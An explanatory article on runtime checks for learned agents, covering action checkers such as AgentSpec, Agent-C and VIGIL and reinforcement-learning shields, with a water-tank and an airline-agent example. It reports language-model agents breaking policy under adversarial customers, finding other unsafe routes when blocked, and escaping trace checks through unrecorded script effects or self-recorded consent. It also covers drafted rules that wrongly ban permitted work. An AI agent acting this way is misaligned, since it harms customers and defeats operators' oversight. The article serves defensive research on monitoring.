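# Runtime checks on learned agents: constraint checkers, shields and the fidelity of the environment model

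## Background: learned agents, runtime checks and two kinds of model

A runtime check on a learned agent is a separate program that examines each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. A *learned agent* is a system that learned how to choose its actions through training. It may be a reinforcement-learning policy, trained by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, or a language-model agent, which is a large language model (LLM) that acts by calling tools such as a database lookup or a payment function.

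*Action checkers* test the proposed action, together with the record of what has happened so far, against written constraints. *Shields* also stop actions that break no constraint now but make a later violation unavoidable. Engineers compute a shield in advance from the constraints and a model of how the agent's surroundings respond. Both come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. Its runtime-verification community grew out of a workshop founded in 2001, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning.

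### Why the check sits outside the agent

An engineer can find out what a conventional valve controller does at 95 litres by reading its code. A neural network's code is little help, because it is the same long series of multiplications whatever the network has learned. The behaviour depends on the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet establish by reading them that a large network never takes a particular action.

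The remaining option is testing, which measures only how often an agent follows the rules. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, gave four language models an airline's written policy and 50 customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the rules in 82% of the tasks, and the three lighter models did so in 58% to 64%. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, report similar figures for retail and airline tasks, with 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. In one of their retail cases, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy in the model's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. Newer models may score higher, but a pass rate on 50 tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent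 will follow the rules on the next one, especially when the customer is trying to get round them.

A separate program is easier to reason about because its size depends on the rules, not on the agent's size. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the work needed to build a shield depends on the specification and a very coarse description of the system. Their construction assumes almost nothing about the learner beyond its inputs and outputs, so the guarantee largely carries over when someone retrains or replaces the agent. However, the small program must itself be correct, because much now depends on it. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) makes this point about monitoring tools in general, which belong to the trusted computing base (the part of a system on which its security rests).

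### A water tank and an airline agent

Two small examples show most of what can go right and wrong. The simpler one, from Alshiekh and colleagues, is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Every second, a learned controller sets the inflow valve to open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whatever the controller does. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds because frequent switching wears out the valve. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, so the agent has to learn by trial which levels use less energy.

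The other example is an airline's service agent, an LLM that chats with customers and calls tools to look up, change and cancel reservations. It comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Barres, Dong and colleagues in which a program simulates the customer. Under the benchmark's policy, the agent may not cancel a reservation if the passenger has already flown any part of it. Otherwise it may cancel on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

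He and colleagues use a shorter version in their worked example. The policy requires the agent to check, before cancelling, that the passenger has flown no part of the trip and that the booking is less than 24 hours old. The cancellation tool cancels the reservation it is given without enforcing either rule.

### Watching, blocking and proving in advance

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between checking an agent against its rules before, during and after execution. The older literature has separate names for most of these checks.

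*Runtime verification*, in the strict sense, only observes a system. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property, and adds that finding a violation typically doesn't change the program's course. The program that does the checking, called a *monitor*, reads a finite record of the run and returns a verdict. It can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on recorded logs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies offline monitoring to tool-call records from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. An offline monitor for the airline would find an improper cancellation in the log the next morning, which would help an auditor but be too late to help the passenger.

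*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes *runtime enforcement* as anticipating incorrect behaviour and countering it before it happens. It distinguishes this from runtime adaptation, where a violation may occur and is then remedied. Action checkers and shields are both enforcers. An enforcer can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or replace one action with another. Which of these makes sense depends on the system. An airline agent whose action is refused can try something else, but a valve has to be open or closed every second, so rejecting one setting means choosing the other.

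*Verification before deployment* is the most ambitious of these. Its best-known automatic form, *model checking*, establishes whether every possible run of a system model has a given property. Someone has to supply the model, however, and the number of states to check is often huge. Monitoring is easier because it only has to determine whether a single observed run is permitted. Leucker and Schallhart note that, for non-deterministic finite automata, the single-run question is complete for the class NLOGSPACE, while the all-runs question is complete for PSPACE, a much harder class. A monitor also works on a black box for which no system model exists, which matters a good deal for neural networks.

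He and colleagues combine the approaches. The language model first writes out a plan, and an automated prover checks it before any tool call. In their example, the plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was 24 hours ago or less. The prover rejects this plan because no path through it includes the required check for flights already flown. They also keep a runtime enforcer, because the prover sometimes fails to finish and the agent may depart from a plan that passed.

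### Traces, safety properties and the notation for them

A *trace* is the sequence of states (or observations) and actions so far. A trace for the tank might be "50 litres, open; 51 litres, open; 52 litres, open". For the airline agent, it is a list of tool calls with their arguments and results.

A *safety property* is a requirement whose every violation shows up in some finite trace and cannot be undone by any continuation. Examples are "the tank never overflows" and "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Many sensible requirements are not safety properties. For example, a rule for file-handling tasks from He and colleagues requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. No unfinished trace refutes this, because the agent may still read the file at the next step, so a program that can only block actions has no action to block. Leucker and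 Schallhart therefore give their monitors a third verdict, "inconclusive", beside true and false. The verdict on "the tank never overflows" stays inconclusive until the first overflow, when it turns false, and it never becomes true while the tank is running.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for such requirements. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- *Always*, written $G$: $G(\text{level} < 100)$ holds if the level is below 100 litres now and at every later step.
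- *Next*, written $X$: $X\,\text{closed}$ holds if the valve is closed one step from now.
- *Until*, written $U$: $(\neg\text{cancel})\;U\;\text{checked}$ holds if the agent makes no cancellation before the flown-status check has succeeded.

Strictly, "until" also requires the check to happen at some point. An agent that never cancels anything has no need to check, so the airline rule really calls for the weaker variant, "weak until", which drops that requirement. The operators nest. Alshiekh and colleagues write half of the valve rule as

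$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it is still closed two and three seconds from now, for three seconds in all. The other half swaps "open" and "closed".

A *finite automaton* can check a formula like this without storing the whole trace. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each new element of the trace. A safety automaton marks some of its states as safe, and a trace satisfies the property if the automaton visits only those states. Six safe states are enough for the valve rule if the valve has been closed for a while at the start: open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same three for closed. If the valve opens when the automaton is in "closed for one second", the automaton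 moves to an error state and stays there. Each step takes one table lookup.

The *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard picture of an agent's surroundings in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, a starting state, actions, a reward for each transition, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. To take invented figures, a tank at 50 litres with the valve open might be at 50 litres a second later with probability 0.2, at 51 with 0.5 and at 52 with 0.3. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

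$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

An overflow enters this sum, if at all, as a low reward. The agent may accept that in exchange for higher rewards elsewhere, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to cause a few overflows before it avoids them. This is why researchers are interested in a separate mechanism that enforces the limit regardless of the reward, both during and after training.

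### The constraint model and the environment model

Judging the worth of a runtime check depends largely on distinguishing two formal descriptions. The *constraint model* is the formal statement of what the agent may and may not do. The *environment model* is the formal statement of what can happen after each action, including events the agent doesn't cause. They look alike because both may consist of formulas or automata over the same traces. But an environment model is a claim about the world and can be false, whereas people choose constraints. The airline could change its 24-hour rule to 48 hours without getting any fact wrong, though a formula can misstate the rule the airline had in mind.

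For the tank, the constraint model contains the three-second rule and the limits on the water level. The environment model contains the flow rates, which imply that the level changes by 0 to +2 litres a second while the valve is open and by −1 to 0 while it is closed. Alshiekh and colleagues write the two models as separate automata and compute the shield from both.

Suppose the level is 97 litres and the valve has been closed for a minute. Opening the valve breaks no constraint, because the level is under 100 litres and the three-second minimum has passed. But given the flow rates, the level may reach 99 litres after one second, and the controller must then either close the valve too early or keep it open and risk an overflow. A checker that has only the constraint model permits the opening, but a shield also uses the flow rates and so forbids it.

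In the airline example, the constraint model is a formula over tool calls. The formula, from He and colleagues, requires that before every cancellation, a flown-status check on the same reservation has found that no flight had been flown. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses the benchmark's fuller policy as "deny" rules, each of which blocks a call under stated conditions. These are different notations for much the same restriction. Bartocci and colleagues use "property" only for the set of permitted traces and "specification" for the text that describes it, so one property can have many specifications.

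The airline's environment model is much less detailed than the tank's. He and colleagues attach a *contract* to each tool, consisting of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. A postcondition might require, for instance, that a successful cancellation returns a reservation with the status "cancelled". A contract covers a single call, so it leaves out whatever happens between calls, such as a departure or a colleague's change to the same booking. The formula has the same gap, because an hour-old check satisfies it even if the passenger has boarded since. So an action checker also assumes that what the tools reported about the world was true and is still true.

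Two questions remain. The first is how action checkers and shields differ in the violations they can prevent and in how much someone must know about the environment to build them. The second is how well their guarantees hold when the model is simpler than the real environment, as it always is in practice. For example, the model may not account for a new pump that delivers 2.3 litres a second or a level sensor that lags by a few seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that the environment model be *conservative*, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more. Whether a model is conservative is hard to verify, because calculations inside the model cannot establish its *fidelity*, which is how far it agrees with the real environment in what matters for the constraints.

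## Checkers that test each proposed action against declared constraints

An action checker uses the constraint model and the trace so far, but not a model of how the environment will respond. In a review of 38 studies of language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues rate this kind of runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on the agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

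### One check, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the airline agent to cancel reservation A1, and the language model produces a call to the cancellation tool with "A1" as its argument. The checker has to intercept this call before it reaches the airline's database. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) hooks its checker into LangChain, a widely used framework for building such agents. The checker runs before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes its task. A call that reaches the database by some other route is not checked.

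Next, the checker turns the call into a structured record. This is easy for a dedicated cancellation tool, because the call already has a name and labelled arguments. It is harder for agents that type shell commands, because many commands can read the same file. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces every call to an *event* with four fields: the kind of action, its arguments by name, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of its output. It recovers the arguments using a catalogue of common commands and by analysing the code of scripts. With this recovery switched off, the share of real violations it caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

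The rule about flown flights also needs facts that the call doesn't contain. The checker can look for them in the trace or query the database. Agent-C, the checker by Kamath and colleagues, supports both. Tool developers supply read-only functions, which Agent-C runs just before a call goes out. In the PayPal refund case, one such function compares the requested account with the payment method on the order.

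Checking some rules requires information about more than one agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper by employees of the vendor Kyvvu, describes a financial firm with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, so only a checker with access to both histories can detect the breach.

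With the facts in hand, the checker can evaluate the rule. Number the events in the trace 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the proposed call as the last one, and write $\text{tool}_t$, $\text{id}_t$ and $\text{out}_t$ for the tool, the reservation number and the result at step $t$. In first-order logic, which adds "for every" ($\forall$) and "there is" ($\exists$) to the usual connectives, the flown-status rule is

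$$\forall t\,\Big(\text{tool}_t=\text{cancel}\;\rightarrow\;\exists t'\,\big(t'<t\,\wedge\,\text{tool}_{t'}=\text{check}\,\wedge\,\text{id}_{t'}=\text{id}_t\,\wedge\,\text{out}_{t'}=\text{unflown}\big)\Big)$$

In words, for every cancellation there is an earlier flown-status check on the same reservation that found no flight flown. Here are two invented traces:

| Step | Passing trace | Failing trace |
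|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up A1 | look up A1 |
| 2 | check A1: unflown | check B7: unflown |
| 3 (proposed) | cancel A1 | cancel A1 |

Both traces contain one cancellation, at step 3. In the passing trace, $t'=2$ meets all four conditions. In the failing trace, step 1 has the wrong tool and step 2 has the wrong reservation, so no value of $t'$ meets all four and the formula is false. A cruder rule that required only some flown-status check before any cancellation would accept the failing trace. It would also allow a cancellation after a check on A1 found that the passenger had flown the first leg.

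The checker then permits the call in the passing trace. For the failing one, AgentSpec, the system Wang and colleagues built, offers four responses: stop the task, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or return the violation to the language model so that it can plan again. Returning the violation works well for the airline, because an agent that learns the trace contains no check on A1 can make the check and try again.

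Asking a person for approval makes sense when the rules leave room for judgement. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a rule can require, but argue that it cannot replace the rules. A large fleet of agents produces more requests than people can review properly, and the trace may already contain a violation by the time a request reaches the reviewer.

### How the rule languages differ

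AgentSpec has the simplest language. A rule consists of a trigger, one or more predicates to check, and a response. The flown-status rule might look like this:

```
rule @flown_status
trigger cancel_reservation
check !unflown_check_on_record
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. It can be a proposed action, a change in the environment (such as rain starting, for a self-driving car) or the end of the task. If every predicate on the "check" line is true, the rule counts as violated and the response follows. The exclamation mark means "not".

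Each predicate is an ordinary Python function that a programmer or a language model has to write, so `unflown_check_on_record` would contain all the logic of the formula above. The function can receive the trace so far, but AgentSpec has no operators for "before" or "after", so the function's author must code the search through earlier events. Writing predicates in Python makes AgentSpec easy to extend, but the code most likely to contain a mistake is then outside the AgentSpec language.

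Agent-C builds the time order into its language. The same rule needs one predicate:

```
Before(cancel(id=r), True,
       f:check(id=q), q == r && output(f) == "unflown")
```

Under this rule, every call to `cancel` must come after a call to `check` that meets the condition on the last line. The `True` applies the rule to all cancellations, and a narrower condition would limit it to some of them. Four other predicates require that one call follow another (`After`), that every call to a tool meet a condition (`Forall`), that some call meet it (`Exists`), or that two calls occur in a given order (`Seq`). Kamath and colleagues translate each predicate into first-order logic, and `Before` becomes a formula like the one above.

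An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then checks the proposed call. Such a solver decides whether a set of logical formulas about numbers, strings and similar data can all be true together. Let $T$ be the facts in the trace, including the proposed call, and let $\Psi$ be the rules. Agent-C permits the call if the solver finds $T \wedge \Psi$ satisfiable. Because $T$ does not specify later events, satisfiability means that some continuation of the trace satisfies the rules.

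Agent-C leaves the future of a trace open to handle obligations such as reading a file back after writing it. An unfinished trace cannot violate such an obligation, because the agent could still read the file later. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker after which no tool call can follow, and runs the solver again. If the file is still unread, Agent-C cannot make the agent read it, but it records the failure and the session ends in an error state.

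It also lets Agent-C avoid dead ends that the rules create. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids closing files. Agent-C then will not open any file, because no continuation satisfies both rules. However, the solver may choose any continuation, including one that the real tools would never produce, so Agent-C can still reach dead ends that the environment creates.

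Agent-C can run its check while the language model is still writing the call. If it has access to the model's probabilities for each next word fragment, it generates the tool's name, then the arguments one at a time, immediately discarding any argument of the wrong type. After the last argument, it runs the solver. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and has the model generate a different call. Commercial providers don't expose these probabilities in full, so with their models Agent-C waits for the complete call and, if it breaks a rule, prompts again from the start. With either method, after a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context and moves on. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, backtracking cut the output by up to 54% compared with prompting again.

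Li and colleagues designed VIGIL for *skills*, reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. Its language has six ready-made forms. "Absence" forbids an event, "precedence" requires one event before another, and "response" requires one event to follow another. The other three set a deadline for the response, require an issue to be resolved by the end of the run, or forbid something during an interval. A variable can tie two events to the same value, as `id` does in the airline rule. VIGIL runs one solver query per rule. When a rule fails, the solver returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which identifies the offending call and gives the agent or its operator a precise explanation.

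VIGIL collects everything in the trace into a *fact base* and treats it as a closed world, in which anything without a record did not happen. If the fact base contains no flown-status check on A1, VIGIL therefore blocks the cancellation. The block is needless if the check was done but not recorded, for example because a colleague checked the flights by phone. Missing records can also hide violations of rules that forbid a step. Li and colleagues give the example of a ban on network traffic, which a run satisfies if its fact base contains no network call. The run would still pass if a script sent data out without leaving a record. Agent-C makes the same assumption about the past, since it fixes every earlier position in the trace.

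Checkers of this kind are older than language-model agents. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes one added to a reinforcement-learning agent that plays Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points, so an agent that learns from the score learns to eat them. The supervisor enforces a "vegan" rule that forbids this. At each step, it translates the state of the game into facts, and a theorem prover determines which moves comply with the rule. The agent then takes the compliant move with the highest estimated value.

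The supervisor's rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. If every available move breaks some rule, the supervisor chooses the least bad one. Pac-Man needs this provision more than an airline does, because the game cannot wait for someone to review a move.

### What the evaluations found

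Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including one that writes and runs code. This agent received 750 risky requests from the benchmark RedCode-Exec, 30 in each of 25 categories such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run code 422 times, and AgentSpec flagged 333 attempts, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but they don't explain the calculation. The flagged share is 91% if we exclude two categories in which none of the agent's programs contained the requested flaw. However, this is still the share of programs flagged, and the people who inspected the 333 flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run.

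The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third test used eight scenarios in which a self-driving system had broken a traffic law or failed to complete its journey. With rules, every run passed. Wang and colleagues wrote the code agent's rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks and took the driving rules from the work that supplied the scenarios. The results are therefore good evidence that AgentSpec can express and apply such rules, but weaker evidence about risks that nobody has listed.

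Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, with no checker, and with DynaGuard, a second language model that reads the written policy and judges each call. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark behind the airline example. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which a simulated customer tries to get something forbidden. The retail results for the open model Qwen3-32B were as follows:

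| Checker | Ordinary tasks that followed the policy | Ordinary tasks also completed | Adversarial tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

Agent-C reached 100% compliance and no harm with all five models in both settings. Without a checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of the ordinary retail tasks but 23.5% of the adversarial ones, and 29.4% of the adversarial tasks ended in harm. Stronger models therefore still had much to gain from a checker when the customer was hostile.

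Kamath and colleagues calculated the 100% compliance figure by analysing each trace after the run. If that analysis applied the same formulas that Agent-C enforced during the run, any lower figure would have meant a bug. The harm figure is more informative because they defined harm separately, using a hand-written list of malicious actions for each adversarial task.

The rise in completed tasks is also notable because a checker could have hindered the agent. The rise didn't hold everywhere. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, Agent-C completed 35.8% and AgentSpec 38.7%. Dantas and colleagues cite another study on τ-bench in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the rules cover those routes and on what the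 agent learns from a refusal.

Li and colleagues evaluated detection on recorded runs. Their main set has 152 runs by agents using skills, and people labelled 72 of them as violations. VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole trace, caught 48 with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec caught 34 with 12 false alarms. Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls, caught 40 with 47 false alarms.

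Two choices by Li and colleagues favour VIGIL on this set. They left out runs whose traces lacked the evidence to judge them, which are the runs a trace checker would handle worst, and they encoded the competing systems' rules themselves. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the best competitor shrank to a few tenths of a point on F1, a score that reflects both missed violations and false alarms. The advantage of checking the whole trace thus appears mainly when the violation depends on several steps.

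Running times differ widely between checkers. AgentSpec needs about 3 milliseconds or less to evaluate its predicates. VIGIL takes 4.4 seconds per run on average. Nearly all of that time goes to a language model that drafts the formal rules, and the solver takes 0.27 seconds. Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per ordinary task with Agent-C than without a checker.

### What a permitted call guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call. Every session that ends normally therefore complies throughout. Sessions that end in the error state have no such guarantee, because an obligation may still be open. A slow solver doesn't weaken the result, because Agent-C permits a call only after the solver has found the formulas satisfiable, and refuses it if the query runs past the two-minute limit.

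The theorem guarantees that the recorded trace satisfies the formulas, not that its entries are still true. Kamath and colleagues assume that the tools' data are consistent and that no other process changes them, but an airline's staff and customers change bookings all day. A lookup immediately before the call leaves less time for a fact to become outdated, but it doesn't help if the database itself is out of date.

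Some entries in the trace are also accurate only if the agent records them correctly. For rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which only records the consent. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would satisfy the formula. The formulas also don't cover the agent's messages to the customer, so the agent can promise a refund without making a tool call.

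A checker can also miss actions inside a script. Li and colleagues assume that their trace is complete, but in one of VIGIL's three misses it wasn't. The policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the source file. The agent ran a script, `secure_archive.py`, that wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the source immediately. The trace contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL reported no violation. More generally, a checker can assess a tool only from what the trace records about it, and a tool may have effects that nobody has described.

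Wang and colleagues define exactly when an AgentSpec rule applies, but they prove no comparable theorem. Two of AgentSpec's four responses also leave the outcome to judgement, since one lets a user approve the action and the other lets the language model that proposed it choose a replacement.

### From written policy to formula

All these guarantees depend on formulas that someone has to derive from a policy in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation for whole planning problems, kept the original meaning. A planning problem is much bigger than a single airline rule, so these figures don't apply directly to such rules. The more general problem is that most of the translations are valid code, so a parser won't find the errors in meaning.

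Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules and examined where the rules failed. For the code agent, the rules stopped 87.3% of risky programs in cases o1 had not seen. Many misses came from rules that fitted the examples too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. For the self-driving car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One rule was supposed to keep the car below 30 km/h in fog or rain but applied only to the fast lane.

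Other drafted rules were too strict. When o1 was told to prevent harm from pouring liquids, it banned pouring altogether, so the household robot could no longer water a plant. Li and colleagues report a similar mistake by Claude Opus 4.6, which drafts VIGIL's rules. A skill restricted *bulk* calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

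Missing exceptions have the same effect. The short airline policy leaves out the fuller version's exception for business-class tickets, so a checker built from it would refuse some legitimate requests. Customers will complain about these refusals, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an agent does the forbidden thing.

Combining correct rules can also change their meaning, as Kamath and colleagues warn for `Before`. Suppose the airline wants the agent to look up a reservation, then check its flown status, and only then cancel. The obvious translation is two rules, "check before cancelling" and "look up before checking". Together they also forbid checking the flown status without a lookup, even when nobody wants to cancel.

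A solver can find outright contradictions before the agent starts. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the empty trace doesn't comply with a specification, no trace does, so a single query on the empty trace reveals whether a set of rules is impossible to satisfy. This test misses many practical conflicts because an agent can comply with the conflicting rules by doing nothing. For example, the empty trace satisfies both "refunds go only to the original payment method" and "refunds never go to a credit card", but together these rules prevent any customer who paid by credit card from getting a refund. To find such a conflict, an engineer can add the requirement that such a customer gets a refund and run the solver again. If the formulas are now unsatisfiable, the rules block something the business wants to allow.

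The logic that Neufeld and colleagues chose for Pac-Man handles conflicts between rules differently, by using a ranking set by whoever wrote the rules. This avoids a standstill, but a wrong ranking is an error in the constraint model.

A solver cannot determine whether a consistent formula means what the policy's author intended, so someone has to test the formula on cases with known answers. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful because they reveal both rules that are too lax and rules that are too strict. SafeAgentBench, the source of the household tasks, contains such pairs. In one, the robot's task is to pour a mug of water over either a laptop or a houseplant. For the airline rule, the failing trace above tests whether the formula ties the check to the right reservation. A second trace, in which the check on A1 finds a flown leg, tests whether the formula takes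 the check's result into account.

Kamath and colleagues tested model-written rules on whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the written retail policy into Agent-C rules, and an agent based on Qwen3-8B then worked under them. The agent complied in 100% of the ordinary retail tasks and completed 42.1%, the same results as with hand-written rules, although the model-written rules contained extra checks. This is more encouraging than the results for o1, but it covers only one policy and one agent. The test also cannot distinguish between sets of rules that differ only in situations the tasks never produce.

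Omissions are hardest to find when the policy is spread over several documents. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. Some occurred because agents ignored a clear rule, but others came from faults in the documents. An example in Cloudflare's skills handled a secret in a way that the skills' own rule forbade. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed, expensive computing jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

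Another case involved skills for *fuzzing* (feeding a program random inputs to make it crash) from the security firm Trail of Bits. One memory-checking tool works properly only if the fuzzer's memory limit is off. The skills mentioned this in separate places, under different option names, but no document stated it as a joint requirement, and the agent left the limits on. Li and colleagues caught the mistake with a rule they had derived from the memory-checking tool's documentation.

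## Shields for reinforcement learning agents

An algorithm by Alshiekh and colleagues produces the shield that stops the tank's controller from opening the valve at 97 litres. Before the agent starts, the algorithm checks every situation that the environment model allows, finds those that can lead to an unavoidable violation, and records which actions avoid them. While the agent runs, the shield only has to track the current situation and look up the permitted actions.

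Roderick Bloem, one of the team, had proposed shields with other colleagues in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to inputs.

### From two automata to a game

The algorithm starts from two automata. The first, the *constraint automaton*, encodes the rules. At each step it reads the agent's action and a label, the observation map's summary of the real state. The tank's rules need only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99. The automaton moves to its error state if the level leaves the middle band or the valve switches too early.

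The *environment automaton* encodes the flow rates. It enters its own error state when the level changes in a way that the flow rates rule out, such as rising while the valve is closed.

The algorithm then runs the two automata side by side, and each state of the combined system is a pair, one state from each automaton. For the tank, each pair consists of a water level, a valve position and the time since the last switch. Alshiekh and colleagues count 602 states, which fits six valve states times 100 levels, plus two special states. The *error state* stands for every broken constraint, and the *paradise state* stands for every case in which the environment departs from the model.

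This combined system becomes a *safety game* between two players, the environment and the controller. In each round, the environment produces an observation and then the controller chooses an action. Treating the tank as an opponent makes the result hold in the worst case that the model allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. It also wins if the game reaches the paradise state, because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

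To find out where the controller can win, the algorithm works backwards. Let $W_0$ be all the game states except the error state, and let $\delta(g,l,a)$ be the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. Each round keeps only the states from which the controller can stay in the set, whatever it observes:

$$W_{i+1}=\{\,g\in W_i \;:\; \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\,\}$$

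When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region $W$. The shield then permits exactly the actions that lead back into it:

$$\lambda(g,l)=\{\,a \;:\; \delta(g,l,a)\in W\,\}$$

### Working backwards through the tank

The tank example is small enough to work through by hand if we count in whole litres. The level rises by at most 2 litres a second while the valve is open and falls by at most 1 litre a second while it is closed.

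Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98 litres. Closing the valve now breaks the three-second rule, but another second with it open may bring the level to 100. The algorithm removes this state, and the one at 99 litres for the same reason. Now suppose the valve has been open for one second at 96 litres. It has to stay open, so a second later the level may be 98 with the valve open for two seconds, which is a state that has already gone. The algorithm therefore removes this state too. Continuing in this way removes nine states:

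| Valve | Levels removed |
|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 96, 97, 98, 99 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 98, 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 1, 2 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 |
| Open or closed for 3 seconds or more | none |

If the valve has been closed for a while at 94 litres, opening it may lead to 96 litres after one second, which is in the table. The shield therefore forbids opening it, but the state is still safe because the controller can leave the valve closed. At 93 litres, the worst case after opening is 95, 97 and then 99 litres, after which the valve can close. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because three seconds of filling at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres.

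The same reasoning gives the lower threshold. Once closed, the valve stays closed for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres, so closing is safe at 4 litres but not at 3. When the level gets too low, the shield makes the controller open the valve and keep it open until the level reaches 4. That can take longer than three seconds, because the outflow may cancel the inflow.

The shield is slightly stricter than the physics requires. A tank at 93.5 litres would reach at most 99.5, which is below 100, but the labels treat everything above 99 as too full.

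Sometimes the algorithm removes every state. If each valve setting had to last 50 seconds, a single opening could add 100 litres, so no controller could guarantee that the tank never overflows or runs dry. An engineer then has to relax a constraint or get better information about the flow rates.

Planning for the worst case can also rule out a lot of harmless behaviour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone flying near buildings in a wind that may push it off course. Cells up to three steps from a building count as dangerous because the wind could blow the wrong way at every step, however unlikely that is. If this restricts the agent too much, a shield can limit the probability of a violation instead.

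### Before or after the agent's choice

A *preemptive* shield (*pre-shield* in most recent papers) gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield, or *post-shield*, checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the agent learns as if its environment had fewer actions. Its learning algorithm has to accept a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. Könighofer and colleagues note that widely used algorithms such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) have "masked" versions that do this. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no such version.

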